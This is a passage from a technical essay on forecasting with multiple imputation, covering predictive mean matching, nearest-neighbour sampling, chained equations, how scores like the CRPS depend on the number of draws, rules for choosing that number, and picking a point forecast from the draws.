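The imputer picks a donor at random and enters its observed value, so the draw is 13.1, 18.4, 15.2, 19.6 or 14.7. The textbook's section on *Predictive mean matching* gives 3, 5 or 10 donors as typical. The method assumes that the missing value has the same distribution as the donors' observed values. Allison (2015), in *Imputation by Predictive Mean Matching*, likes that the results are realistic. If the original data are skewed, bounded or whole numbers, the imputed values are too.

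The matching step can reflect uncertainty in the parameters. In *mice.impute.pmm*, the documentation for an R function, Vink, van Buuren and Groothuis-Oudshoorn predict values for the donors with the estimated coefficients and for the incomplete row with randomly drawn ones, so the pool of donors changes from one imputation to the next. The method in SAS's *Monotone and FCS Predictive Mean Matching Methods* also first draws new parameters, and then imputes an observed value.

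As printed, the equations in Wen and colleagues' wind power preprint depart from this practice by drawing from the donors' *predicted* values. In the example, the draws would come from 15.7, 15.9, 16.0, 16.2 and 16.4, which have a standard deviation of 0.24, against 2.4 for the observed values. The imputer chose the donors because their predictions were close together, so drawing the predictions removes nearly all the noise that the draws are meant to include.

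The preprint has a placeholder instead of a link to the code, so the equations cannot be compared with the program. The results suggest that the program drew observed values. Wen and colleagues check whether the right share of outcomes falls below each predicted quantile. At one hour ahead, with 20% of the data missing, the average deviation is 2.8 percentage points. If the draws had almost no spread, every predicted quantile would be close to the point forecast, about half the outcomes would fall below it, and the average deviation would be around 25 points. Missing inputs would add some spread, but probably not enough to reduce the deviation to 2.8. I think the equations contain a notation error, but anyone reimplementing the method from them would need to copy the observed values.

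A very flexible model can cause a milder version of the same problem. If the model has partly memorised its training rows, each donor's prediction is too close to its own outcome, and the pool of observed values becomes too narrow. One remedy is to predict each donor's outcome using only the trees that were not trained on that donor.

### How many donors

Five donors are too few for a forecast interval. If the missing value comes from the same distribution as the donors' values, it is equally likely to fall in any of six positions: below the lowest, above the highest or in one of the four gaps between them. The range from the lowest donor to the highest covers four of the six positions, so it contains the outcome 67% of the time. Ten donors give 82%, and 39 are needed to reach 95%. Increasing $L$ does not help because it adds no donors.

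In 2014, SPSS and Stata used one donor by default and Solas used ten, according to *Tuning multiple imputation by predictive mean matching and local residual draws* by Morris, White and Royston. Murray repeats their warning that a single donor makes the imputations improper. The problem would be worse in a forecast with frozen models and complete inputs, because all $L$ draws would be the same number.

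A bigger donor pool includes less similar rows. This is a real drawback in a small table, but seven years of hourly wind data should contain 40 close matches for most hours. Close matches are harder to find for rare hours. *Towards an MI-proper Predictive Mean Matching* stresses that the quality of the imputations depends on having donors nearby, and says that the method makes no sense for truncated data.

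Copied values also never fall outside the observed range. If the strongest wind on record is 24 km/h, no draw will exceed 24, even if the model predicts 26. Murray describes an alternative, which adds the donor's residual to the new prediction instead of copying the donor's value. For Saturday that gives 13.4, 18.5, 15.2, 19.4 and 14.3, which are close to the copied values. But with a prediction of 26, donor D's residual would give 29.4. Schenker and Taylor found that the two versions performed similarly in simulations. A forecaster who worries about record winds has a reason to prefer residuals, although they may occasionally produce a negative wind speed. Residuals only partly solve the problem for a random forest, because its predictions are averages of past outcomes and cannot fall outside the observed range either.

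### Sampling from the nearest neighbours

Predictive mean matching compares rows only by their predicted means. A row from settled weather and a row from an approaching storm can both have a predicted wind speed of 16 km/h. The donor pool will then mix outcomes from a narrow distribution with outcomes from a wide one.

Pashmchi, Benoit and Kanagawa (2025), in *kNNSampler*, match on the inputs themselves. Their method finds the $k$ rows whose inputs are most like those of the incomplete row, picks one at random and copies its outcome. The popular kNNImputer finds neighbours in the same way but enters their average. Survey statisticians have long used close relatives of kNNSampler under the name "hot deck", including for the Current Population Survey, but with little theory behind them. Pashmchi and colleagues prove that the distribution of the neighbours' outcomes converges to the true one.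 Leaving out constants that do not depend on $n$ or $k$, their bound is

$$\text{squared error} \;\lesssim\; \frac{\ln n}{k} + \left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{2/d},$$

where $n$ is the number of complete rows, $d$ is the number of dimensions in which the inputs really vary, and the error is a distance between the two distributions.

The first term is large when there are too few neighbours and the second when they are too far away. Both go to zero if $k$ grows faster than $\ln n$ but slower than $n$. A fixed $k$ of 5, the default in scikit-learn's KNNImputer, does not meet this condition. The best balance comes from letting $k$ grow in proportion to $n^{2/(2+d)}$. If we ignore the logarithm, halving the squared error then takes about 2.8 times as much data if $d$ is 1, and 16 times as much if $d$ is 6.

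The proof also requires that the distribution of outcomes change smoothly with the inputs and that the complete rows cover the region where the incomplete ones lie. Tomorrow's forecast may not meet the second requirement if today's weather is unlike anything on record. The proof also assumes that rows are independent. Successive rows of a forecasting table share most of their readings, so the proof does not directly cover forecasts of this kind.

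In one experiment, Pashmchi and colleagues generated outcomes equal to a single input plus skewed noise that is never negative. They deleted 200 outcomes and compared the fills with the true values in two ways. One was RMSE. The other was energy distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. These are the averages over ten runs with 3,000 rows:

| Method | Energy distance | RMSE |
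|---|---|---|
| kNNSampler | 0.027 | 2.69 |
| kNN×KDE (draws from a smoothed version of nearby outcomes) | 0.036 | 2.88 |
| Random forest prediction | 0.076 | 2.34 |
| kNNImputer | 0.200 | 2.12 |
| Linear prediction | 0.585 | 1.89 |

The straight line has the lowest RMSE but by far the worst distribution. The difference between the two sampling methods is small compared with the variation between runs, and they performed equally well with 9,000 rows.

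The difference was clearer on real data, 67,698 pairs of sunlight and solar panel output. With 10,000 rows, the energy distance was 1.86 for kNNSampler and 3.33 for kNN×KDE. With 60,000 rows, it was 0.15 and 1.93. kNN×KDE smooths with the same width everywhere, which fits badly where the spread of output varies and where output cannot go below zero. *Stochastic kNN-based Imputation for Recovering Missing Value Distributions* (Pashmchi, 2026), a later thesis on solar forecasting, reports that stochastic kNN imputation gave better calibrated uncertainty than kNNImputer and similar point accuracy.

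Pashmchi and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments on recovering distributions all use a single input, which is the easiest case for a method based on neighbours. They choose $k$ by minimising squared error, which suits estimating the mean, but they say that a distributional measure should replace it.

Another objection comes from Rubin's theory, because kNNSampler treats the neighbours' outcomes as the exact distribution. Murray notes that this makes a plain hot deck improper, even for estimating a population mean. The usual repair, the approximate Bayesian bootstrap, resamples the pool with replacement and then draws from the resample. This doesn't change a forecast of one value, because each donor is still equally likely to supply the draw. It matters when one imputation fills several cells from the same pool, because the cells then share a resample and tend to err in the same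 direction, as they should if the pool is unrepresentative. A forecaster who adds up several future values would want this shared error.

### When the chain misbehaves

Models written separately for each column may not be consistent with any joint distribution. Suppose one model sets Friday's deviation from its average to 1.2 times Saturday's, plus noise, and another sets Saturday's to 0.9 times Friday's, plus noise. Each round of filling in both days multiplies the deviation by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, so the imputed values move away from their averages without limit.

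Slopes estimated by least squares from the same complete rows cannot do this, because their product is the squared correlation, which is never more than 1. This may partly explain why such failures are rare in practice. Murray describes examples by Li, Yu and Rubin in which the fills diverge, or settle on different distributions depending on the order of the columns. Those examples use preset parameters, and Zhu and Raghunathan found that estimating the parameters removes at least some of these problems. A squared term in one column's model can be enough to create a milder conflict. Wen and colleagues accept the risk as relatively minor, especially when few values are missing. Their chain uses predictive mean matching, and Murray calls the theory for such chains entirely open.

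Murray thinks it is a mistake to choose simpler column models just to make them compatible. In a large test by Murray and Reiter on US household survey data, a flexible joint model did better than chained equations with default settings. The chained equations seemed to do worse mainly because of bias from badly specified models.

Forecasters can sometimes avoid the problem by using the order of time. If each column's model uses only earlier columns, the models always multiply to a valid joint distribution:

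$$p(\text{Thu})\;p(\text{Fri} \mid \text{Thu})\;p(\text{Sat} \mid \text{Thu}, \text{Fri}).$$

In the row worked by hand, the forecaster could finish in one pass by drawing Friday's value given Thursday's, then Saturday's given Friday's. This method fails when an observed reading follows the gap, because the imputed values must also be consistent with that reading.

A chain can also be stopped too early. According to the documentation of miceforest, a Python package for chained equations, more than five rounds are seldom necessary, and five were plenty for the three-column row. But if a row has six daily inputs, the number of lagged readings that Wen and colleagues use, and only the oldest was observed, at 15 km/h, the exact mean for the next day under the same wind rule is 11.3. When a chain starts from zeros, its draws average only 9.6 after ten rounds, because information from the one real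 reading passes gradually through the five imputed ones. Starting from the long-run average of 10 raises the average of the draws to 11.0.

Random forests will not behave exactly like this linear rule, but long gaps are likely to slow them down too. Convergence in training is little evidence that the draws for such a row have converged. A simple test is to run the row many times from each of two very different starting points, say 0 and 25 km/h, and continue until the two average draws agree. Murray also suggests plotting summary statistics from round to round and visiting the columns in random order.

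### Checking the draws

A chain can converge to a bad distribution, so checking convergence is not enough. In a posterior predictive check, which Murray credits to He and Zaslavsky for this use, the imputer generates entirely synthetic data sets from the imputation model and compares them with the completed real ones. Suppose the wind exceeds 20 km/h on 8% of days in the completed records, but on only 3% to 5% of days across 500 synthetic data sets. The model produces too few strong winds, and its forecasts probably will too. The check can reveal only faults that affect the statistics the imputer chooses to compare. The same model might reproduce the average wind speed, in which case comparing only averages would miss the shortage of strong winds.

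Plotting the imputed values against the observed ones takes less work, but the plot is easier to misread. For example, if sensors fail mostly in winter, when the wind is stronger, the imputed values should be higher than the observed ones.

The most direct test is to hide some known values and impute them. In *A Practical Guide to Modern Imputation*, Näf (2026) rejects RMSE for scoring the imputed values, as van Buuren does, and recommends the energy-I-Score. This score compares the whole set of draws for each hidden value with the true value. It is based on the energy score, which for a single number is the same as the CRPS that forecasters already use.

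Näf tests the score on an artificial table of 5,000 rows and five variables, with a deliberately awkward pattern of missing values. Three versions of chained equations that draw from tree-based models score 0.187, 0.191 and 0.225, where lower is better. Two methods that fill in predictions instead of random draws, missForest and nearest-neighbour averaging, score 0.243 and 0.287. Those two also estimate the 10% quantile of one variable less accurately than ignoring the missing values does. The score is less reliable for fine distinctions, since it ranks the three tree-based methods in the opposite order to their accuracy on the quantile. It can also be slow to compute.

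Näf also worries that deleting values at random can change why values are missing. This matters less in forecasting, because the forecaster can fit the models to the early part of a record and hide the last cell of each later row, which is how the future value will be missing in real use.

Tree-based imputers usually leave out parameter uncertainty, and Näf warns that Rubin's rules then tend to give confidence intervals that are too short. Näf would keep these imputers but replace Rubin's rules with the bootstrap, resampling the rows and imputing again from scratch each time, 30 times in the example. With 2,000 rows, the 95% intervals for the quantile then had about the right coverage for all three tree-based methods, but 45.5% coverage for nearest-neighbour averaging, whose estimates are badly biased. Näf admits that no deep theory supports the procedure. For tables with fewer than about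 200 rows, the guide suggests that a simple parametric model may work better than trees.

A forecaster could apply this idea by training a separate set of models on each of several resampled tables and taking some of the $L$ draws from each set, to avoid relying on one fixed set. Resampling blocks of consecutive rows would be safer than resampling single rows, because neighbouring rows overlap. Wen and colleagues report a training time of 41 minutes, so training 30 sets would take about 20 hours on the same machine. That time would be needed only when the models are retrained, not for every forecast.

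## The error of one draw and of an average of many

Van Buuren's warning that "imputation is not prediction" can be consistent with forecasters getting good predictions by averaging imputations, because van Buuren's simulation scores single draws and forecasters score the average. In that simulation, random fills had an RMSE of 1.025 and deterministic fills had an RMSE of 0.725. The ratio is 1.414, which is the square root of 2 to three decimal places, and a short calculation shows why.

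### Why one draw doubles the squared error

Suppose that the future value $Y$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ given everything observed, and that the $L$ draws come independently from the same distribution. Write $\hat y_L$ for their mean. The forecast then misses by

$$Y - \hat y_L = (Y - \mu) - (\hat y_L - \mu).$$

The first part is the outcome's own departure from its mean, which no forecaster could have foreseen. The second is the luck of the draws. The two are independent, so their variances add:

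$$E\left[(Y - \hat y_L)^2\right] = \sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{L} = \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{L}\right).$$

A forecaster who reported $\mu$ would have an expected squared error of $\sigma^2$. Reporting a single draw doubles this to $2\sigma^2$, because the forecaster is using one random value to predict another. The table shows how quickly averaging removes the excess error. Its last column uses the predictive variance of 9.76 from the example with the failed wind sensor, where reporting $\mu$ would give an RMSE of 3.12 km/h.

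| $L$ | Squared error ÷ that of the true mean | RMSE ÷ that of the true mean | RMSE in the wind example (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.414 | 4.42 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 1.095 | 3.42 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.049 | 3.28 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 1.025 | 3.20 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.005 | 3.14 |

The code in *Imputation is not prediction* makes five random fills for each missing value (the software's default), computes an RMSE for each completed data set and averages the RMSEs, not the fills. Averaging the five fills should have given an RMSE of about 0.725 × 1.095 = 0.79. Even a million fills would only have matched the regression prediction's RMSE of 0.725, because the average of the fills converges to that prediction. Averaging draws is worth doing when the mean has no simple formula, for instance when inputs are missing and the forecasting rule is nonlinear.

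Van Buuren's 2026 paper gives a second check. It deletes half of the outcomes from samples of 1,000 rows, fills them in by both methods and repeats this 200 times. Where the inputs explain 80% of the variance, the mean squared error is 0.10 for predictions and 0.20 for draws. Where they explain 20%, it is 0.40 and 0.80. (The code averages over the whole column, including the observed half, where the error is zero. Per missing value the errors are twice as large, and the ratio is the same.)

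### What the average loses

Van Buuren's case against minimising squared error concerns what happens after the gaps are full. These are the results for the data in which the inputs explain 20% of the variance and every outcome had the same chance of going missing:

| | Complete data | Filled with predictions | Filled with draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the outcome | 1.04 | 0.82 | 1.04 |
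| Share above the complete data's 90th percentile | 10.0% | 5.4% | 10.1% |
| Correlation with the first input | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Slope when the outcome predicts the first input | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.32 |

The predictions have half the squared error and distort every quantity in the table. They don't distort the average of the outcome, or the slope when the first input predicts the outcome. The distortions are much smaller when the inputs explain 80% of the variance, because there is less noise to leave out.

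Averaging the draws before analysing them brings the distortions back. The noise variance in these data is 0.8, but an average of five fills keeps only a fifth of it, 0.16. As $L$ grows, the averaged table approaches the table of predictions. Van Buuren's *Flexible Imputation of Missing Data* therefore lists averaging the imputed data among the workflows to avoid. It is better to analyse each completed table separately and then combine the estimates.

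Averaging the draws does no harm when a forecaster needs only one number for one cell, because no later analysis depends on it. But someone who makes point forecasts for a whole year and then counts how many exceed 20 km/h will find too few windy days, for the same reason that 10.0% became 5.4%. The count should come from the individual draws.

The confusion is common enough that van Buuren and Oberman (2026) addressed it in *Is the Most Likely Value Also the Best Imputation?*, a comment for a journal of child-health epidemiology. *Missing data in ecology*, a review, recommends reserving "imputation" for missing items in units that belong to the data set, where the imputed values should reproduce the means, variances and correlations of the observed data. It recommends "prediction" for units outside the data set, where the aim is to come close to the true value and state the uncertainty.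 The last row of a forecasting table fits both definitions. Its draws should meet the standard for imputation, and their average should meet the standard for prediction.

### Tails need more draws

The mean is one of the easiest features of a distribution to estimate from draws. If the variance is finite, the mean of $L$ independent draws has a sampling error of $\sigma/\sqrt{L}$, whatever the shape of the distribution. Weather forecasters call a set of draws an ensemble and each draw a member. *How large does an ensemble need to be?* (LMU Munich, 2022) reports that the sampling error of the ensemble mean was proportional to $1/\sqrt{L}$ for every weather variable examined, even with fewer than ten members, although some variables, such as rainfall, are highly skewed.

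For a quantile $q_p$, the value that the outcome stays below with probability $p$, the sampling error in a large sample is about

$$\frac{1}{f(q_p)}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{L}},$$

where $f$ is the predictive density. The density is low in the tails, so few draws land near an extreme quantile to pin it down. For a standard normal distribution the formula gives:

| Feature | Sampling error with $L = 100$ | Draws for an error of 0.10 |
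|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.10 | 100 |
| Median | 0.13 | 160 |
| 95th percentile | 0.21 | 450 |
| 97.5th percentile | 0.27 | 710 |
| 99th percentile | 0.37 | 1,400 |

Probabilities of rare events are even harder to estimate. In the wind example, the chance of a speed above 20 km/h is about 0.36%. A forecaster with 100 draws has a 70% chance of seeing none above 20 km/h and reporting a probability of zero. Estimating that probability to within about a tenth of its value takes about 28,000 draws.

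The quantile can also be estimated by fitting a normal distribution to the draws and reading the quantile off the fitted curve. With 100 draws, this cuts the error in the 95th percentile from 0.21 to about 0.15 if the predictive distribution is normal. If it isn't, the fitted quantile will generally converge to the wrong value as $L$ grows.

### Scoring a finite set of draws

The CRPS has the same inflation factor as the squared error. Let $\Delta$ be the expected distance between two independent draws from the correct distribution. The outcome behaves like one more draw, so the first term of the CRPS, the distance from the draws to the outcome, averages $\Delta$. The second term runs over $L^2$ pairs, but $L$ of these pair a draw with itself at a distance of zero, so it averages $\tfrac12(1 - 1/L)\Delta$. Subtracting gives

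$$E[\text{CRPS}] = \Delta - \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{L}\right)\Delta = \frac{\Delta}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{L}\right).$$

Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008) derive this result and a more general one in *On the effect of ensemble size*. Even when the draws come from the wrong distribution, a finite $L$ adds $\Delta/(2L)$ to the expected score, where $\Delta$ is now the expected distance between two of the forecaster's draws. The gain from extra draws therefore depends on how spread out they are, not on the outcomes.

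Leutbecher, in *How many ensemble members are desirable?*, applies this rule to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which was running 50 members. Using 100 would improve the CRPS by 1%, and using 20 would worsen it by 3%. Results from the centre's own ensemble, with up to 200 members, follow the rule reasonably well even though its forecasts are not perfectly reliable. Scores for quantiles in the tails are considerably more sensitive to the number of members. Leutbecher notes that this matters most to users whose precautions cost little compared with the damage they prevent, since such users act on small probabilities.

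A small $L$ also gives forecasters a reason to be overconfident. Suppose the outcome is normal and a forecaster draws from a normal distribution whose standard deviation they can choose. With ten draws, the expected CRPS is lowest when that standard deviation is 82% of the true one. With two draws the best choice is 38%, and with one draw it is zero, which means reporting the mean.

The "fair" version of the score removes this incentive by leaving out the pairs that match a draw with itself:

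$$\text{CRPS}_{\text{fair}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}|\tilde y_i - y| - \frac{1}{2L(L-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j \ne i}|\tilde y_i - \tilde y_j|.$$

For the draws 17, 13, 19 and 15 and an outcome of 18, the average distance between two different draws is 3.33, so the fair score is 2.5 − 1.67 = 0.83, compared with an ordinary score of 1.25. On average, the fair score equals the score the same model would get with infinitely many draws.

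Squared error has a matching correction, which *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) takes from Leutbecher and Palmer. The correction subtracts $s^2/L$ from each squared error, where $s^2$ is the sample variance of the draws and $L$ is the number of draws. The four draws have a variance of 6.67, so a squared error of 4 becomes 4 − 1.67 = 2.33. A single corrected value can be negative, and only the average over many forecasts is meaningful.

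The corrected scores are suited to comparing two models that used different numbers of draws. Without the correction, the model with more draws has an advantage unrelated to its quality. For example, *Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching* (2025) reports that the score of a generative weather model kept improving up to 256 samples, but cautions that this score is uncorrected. Some improvement is expected for any model, but going from 128 to 256 correct, independent draws should improve the score by only about 0.4%.

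The ordinary score is better for judging the forecasts that users receive, because users never get infinitely many draws. *WeatherNext 3* (2026), a paper on a global weather model, reports the ordinary CRPS for this reason and because the fair score requires independent ensemble members, while the model's members are not independent. With about 50 members, the two scores differ little anyway.

*Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* (Roberts, 2026) shows that when members are dependent, a forecast's fair score can improve while the forecast gets worse. Weather services often correct an ensemble after running it, and some methods adjust each member using all the others. Roberts analyses a simple one, which rescales the ensemble mean and each member's distance from it to minimise the expected fair CRPS. For ten members that were already perfectly reliable, with a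 predictable signal much larger than the noise, this method widens the distances by about 24%, which improves the fair score but makes the forecast worse. A neural network that shares information between members had the same problem on real temperature forecasts. An alternative that processes each member separately kept or improved reliability, whether Roberts trained it on 3 or 9 members and applied it to 9 or 100.

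The factor $1 + 1/L$ also enters the usual check on whether draws are wide enough, which compares their variance with the squared error of their mean. If the draws are correct, the average squared error should be $(1 + 1/L)$ times the average $s^2$, or $(L+1)/(L-1)$ times the average variance if the variance is computed with $L$ instead of $L - 1$ in the denominator. With ten draws the second factor is 1.22, so a forecaster who leaves it out will conclude that correct draws are too narrow. *Unbiased calculation, evaluation, and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024) finds this error in a calibration method common in seasonal forecasting, where it makes small ensembles too wide.

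### Averaging means instead of outcomes

A forecaster who wants only the mean can reduce the luck of the draws without increasing $L$. In the wind example, the forecaster can average the conditional means (tomorrow's mean speed given each drawn $X$) and leave out the noise, which averages zero and so adds only error to the estimate. The variance of the outcomes splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{9.76}_{\text{outcomes}} = \underbrace{5.76}_{\text{conditional means}} + \underbrace{4}_{\text{noise}}.$$

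Averaging the outcomes gives a simulation variance of $9.76/L$, and averaging the conditional means gives $5.76/L$. A hundred conditional means therefore give the same simulation variance as about 169 outcomes. In the six rounds worked out earlier, the conditional means average 11.45 and the outcomes average 11.37, while the exact value is 11.6.

The saving from averaging conditional means instead of draws depends on where the uncertainty comes from. If every input is present and the parameters are fixed, the conditional mean is the same in every round, so one calculation is enough. If nearly all the uncertainty is about the input, using means instead of draws removes little noise. The same method works with chained equations, because the model for the last column produces a prediction in each round before it draws a value.

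The idea extends to the whole distribution. For each draw of $X$, the speed tomorrow is normal with a known mean and a variance of 4, and the average of these normal curves estimates the predictive distribution. In the six rounds no outcome exceeded 20 km/h, so counting gives a probability of zero for speeds above 20 km/h. Averaging the six curves gives 0.07%, which is still well below the exact 0.36% because six values of $X$ are too few.

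Krüger, Lerch and colleagues call this the mixture-of-parameters method in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (2016). They tested it on simulated forecasts whose true distribution they knew, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. The average of 150 conditional distributions was typically closer to the truth, as measured by the CRPS, than a smoothed curve fitted to 20,000 simulated outcomes. Fifty were enough under the logarithmic score, which depends on the predictive density at the outcome and is very sensitive to the tails.

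Few forecasters should expect a reduction that large. The conditional distributions in that experiment were all normal, centred on zero, and differed only in width, so averaging even a handful of them gave nearly the right shape. In the wind example, the centres vary with $X$, so the forecaster still needs many values of $X$ to cover them.

Krüger and colleagues also forecast the quarterly growth of the US economy for 74 quarters from 1996 to 2014, running the simulation 16 times with different random seeds. The mixture-of-parameters scores varied least between runs at every sample size and tended to be the best. But the method needs a formula for each conditional distribution. When a program produces only simulated outcomes, Krüger and colleagues recommend computing the CRPS from those outcomes without smoothing them.

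### Draws that resemble one another

The $1/L$ rule assumes independent draws, and an imputation chain does not produce them if the forecaster keeps the value from every round. Each round starts from the fills of the last, so consecutive values tend to be high or low together. If $\rho_k$ is the correlation between draws $k$ rounds apart, the variance of the mean of a long run is about $\sigma^2/L_{\text{eff}}$, with

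$$L_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L}{1 + 2(\rho_1 + \rho_2 + \dots)}.$$

This is the effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would estimate the mean equally well. In the chain worked by hand for Thursday, Friday and Saturday, consecutive values for Saturday have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.488 = 0.39, and each further round multiplies the correlation by 0.39 again. A thousand rounds are worth about 440 independent draws. If the correlation were 0.9, they would be worth about 53.

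Starting a separate chain for every draw, as Wen and colleagues do, avoids the correlation but uses most of the computation to let the chains settle. At ten rounds per chain, a thousand rounds yield 100 independent draws. One long chain is more efficient here, although a forecaster with a single chain may not notice if it gets stuck. A few long chains from different starting points are a reasonable compromise.

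Some forecasters thin a chain, keeping perhaps every third value, to make the draws more nearly independent. From a thousand rounds, that leaves 333 values, which carry about as much information as 296 independent draws, a third less than the full chain. Krüger and colleagues find thinning justified only when a forecaster wants a small sample, for example to save storage, and then averages conditional distributions.

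More rounds do eventually overcome the correlation within a chain. They cannot overcome an error that all the draws share. If every pair of draws has the same correlation $\rho$, the variance of their mean is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{L}\right),$$

which never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$. A forecaster who draws today's missing wind reading once and reuses it for every draw of tomorrow's speed has $\rho$ = 5.76/9.76 = 0.59. A million such draws estimate the mean no better than 1.7 independent ones.

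When redrawing the input takes a lot of computation, a forecaster can draw fewer inputs and add several noise terms to each. Twenty values of $X$ with five noise terms each give 100 draws, and the simulation variance of their mean is 5.76/20 + 4/100 = 0.33. A fresh $X$ for each of the 100 draws would reduce it to 0.10.

### What more draws cannot remove

So far the draws have come from the correct predictive distribution. If their mean is wrong by $b$ and their variance is $s^2$, the expected squared error of the average of $L$ independent draws is

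$$\sigma^2 + b^2 + \frac{s^2}{L}.$$

Only the last term depends on $L$. If the model in the wind example forecasts 1 km/h too high on average but has the right spread, the expected squared error is 11.74 with ten draws, 10.86 with a hundred and 10.76 with a million. The bias contributes 1 to each of these figures. Past a hundred draws or so, the forecaster would do better to improve the model than to add draws.

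Uncertainty about the parameters behaves differently, because more data can reduce it. When a forecaster estimates an unknown mean from $n$ independent readings of variance $\sigma^2$, the predictive variance is $\sigma^2(1 + 1/n)$, and the average of $L$ draws has an expected squared error of

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right)\left(1 + \frac{1}{L}\right).$$

Ten readings and ten draws give $1.21\sigma^2$. A million draws bring this down to $1.10\sigma^2$, and only more readings can take it lower.

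Fast convergence doesn't show that a model is good either. If a forecaster plugs in 12 for the missing wind reading, the simulation variance is only $4/L$, less than half that of the correct method, but the draws converge to a distribution that is too narrow.

### Choosing the number of draws

Statisticians have proposed rules for the number of imputations that give answers from two to several hundred, because the rules were designed for different targets. Most of them use the fraction of missing information, $\gamma$, which is the share of an estimate's variance that would disappear if the data were complete. It is usually smaller than the share of values that are missing, because the observed data help to predict the missing values. In an example from *How many imputations do you need?* (von Hippel, 2016), 76% of the body mass readings are missing from one round of a survey of US schoolchildren,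 but other rounds predict them so well that $\gamma$ is only about 0.38.

By Rubin's rule, the variance of a point estimate from $L$ imputations is $1 + \gamma/L$ times what it would be with infinitely many, where $\gamma$ is the fraction of missing information. With $\gamma = 0.3$ and five imputations, the variance is 6% larger and a confidence interval about 3% longer. This is the basis for the old advice that two to ten imputations are enough.

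White, Royston and Wood wanted results that another analyst could reproduce by imputing the same data again. According to van Buuren's *How many imputations?*, their rule is to set the number of imputations equal to the percentage of incomplete cases, so 30 if 30% of the rows have a missing value. The random error in an estimate is then about a tenth of its standard error, and a p-value of 0.05 typically changes by about 0.01. The rule is meant for fractions of missing information up to 0.5 and has become the standard in medical research.

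Von Hippel aims at a reproducible standard error, which takes more imputations when much of the information is missing. If the standard error should typically vary by a proportion $c$ from one set of imputations to the next, the rule is

$$L = 1 + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\gamma}{c}\right)^2.$$

The table compares the three rules, taking the share of incomplete cases to equal $\gamma$.

| $\gamma$ | Rubin: variance within 5% of its limit | White and co-authors: reproducible tests and estimates | von Hippel: standard error varies by 5% |
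|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 30 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 50 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 18 | – | 163 |
| 1 | 20 | – | 201 |

Analysts rarely know $\gamma$ in advance, so von Hippel suggests estimating it from a pilot run and putting the upper end of its 95% confidence interval into the formula. Using a very small pilot tends to increase the number of imputations required in the final run. In 100 repetitions with the schoolchildren's data, the number required after a pilot of 5 imputations ranged from 4 to 266 and averaged 97. After a pilot of 20, it averaged 62.

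Forecasters can skip the pilot because $\gamma$ is 1, since anyone with the complete data would know the future value exactly. The last row of the table therefore applies. Rubin's factor becomes $1 + 1/L$, and 20 draws keep the squared error of the point forecast within 5% of its minimum. Von Hippel's rule becomes a rule for the spread of the forecast, since for normal draws the standard deviation varies by a proportion of about $1/\sqrt{2(L-1)}$. This proportion is about 35% with 5 draws, and reducing it to 5% takes 201. For ordinary data analysis, Van Buuren similarly advises 5 to 20 imputations for point estimates and perhaps 200 for approximating a full distribution.

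None of these rules was designed for estimating the ends of a 95% prediction interval. For a normal distribution, estimating each end to within a tenth of a standard deviation takes about 710 independent draws, and heavy-tailed distributions need more.

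## When the mean of the draws is the right forecast to report

Once a forecaster has enough draws, somebody usually wants a single number from them. Averaging is so common that Wen and colleagues give the mean of the predictive distribution as the usual definition of a point forecast. The argument for it has four premises:

- The draws come from the right predictive distribution.
- That distribution has a mean.
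- The cost of a miss is proportional to its square.
- The quantity that the forecaster averages is the one that the user wants to know.

Given these, the proof is short. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the future value $Y$, and let $a$ be any number that the forecaster might report. The miss $Y - a$ is the sum of $Y - \mu$, which averages zero, and the constant $\mu - a$. Squaring and averaging gives

$$E\left[(Y-a)^2\right] = \operatorname{Var}(Y) + (\mu - a)^2.$$

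The forecaster cannot change the variance, and the last term is zero only if $a = \mu$. In the example with the failed wind sensor, the mean is 11.6 km/h and the variance is 9.76. Reporting 13 km/h instead of the mean raises the expected squared error from 9.76 to 11.72.

The mean of the draws can be right even when the premise about the draws doesn't fully hold. For the missing wind reading, the plug-in draws are too narrow, so their 75th percentile is 12.9 when it should be 13.7, but their mean is still right.

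### What a miss costs

A bakery has eight draws for tomorrow's demand: 40, 44, 47, 50, 52, 57, 66 and 84 loaves. Their mean is 55. Real use would require more draws, but eight can be checked by hand.

If the loss is proportional to the size of the miss, the best forecast is the median. Raising the forecast by one loaf increases the miss by one for each draw below it and reduces the miss by one for each draw above it, so raising it helps as long as more than half of the draws are higher. Raising it stops helping between 50 and 52, where half of the draws are higher. The average miss is 9.75 loaves for a forecast of 51 and 10.5 for the mean.

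Now suppose that each loaf short costs the bakery £3 in lost custom, while each unsold loaf costs £1. Baking one more loaf loses £1 if demand is below the amount baked and saves £3 if demand is above it. Let $F(q)$ be the probability that demand is at most $q$. The expected loss and saving balance when

$$1 \times F(q) = 3 \times \left(1 - F(q)\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad F(q) = \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

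The bakery should therefore bake the 75th percentile of the draws, which is any number from 57 to 66. Baking 60 loaves costs £20 a day on average, compared with £21 for the mean and £23.50 for a median of 51. With other costs, the right quantile is the cost of a shortage divided by the sum of the two costs. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) gives the same rule and treats every point forecast as a decision to be justified by its consequences.

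For a loss that has no convenient formula, the forecaster can try each candidate $x$ on the draws and keep the one with the lowest average loss:

$$\hat x = \arg\min_x \; \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} S(x, \tilde y_i),$$

where $S(x, y)$ is the loss from forecasting $x$ when the outcome is $y$. The bakery's eight draws give these answers:

| Loss | Best forecast (loaves) |
|---|---|
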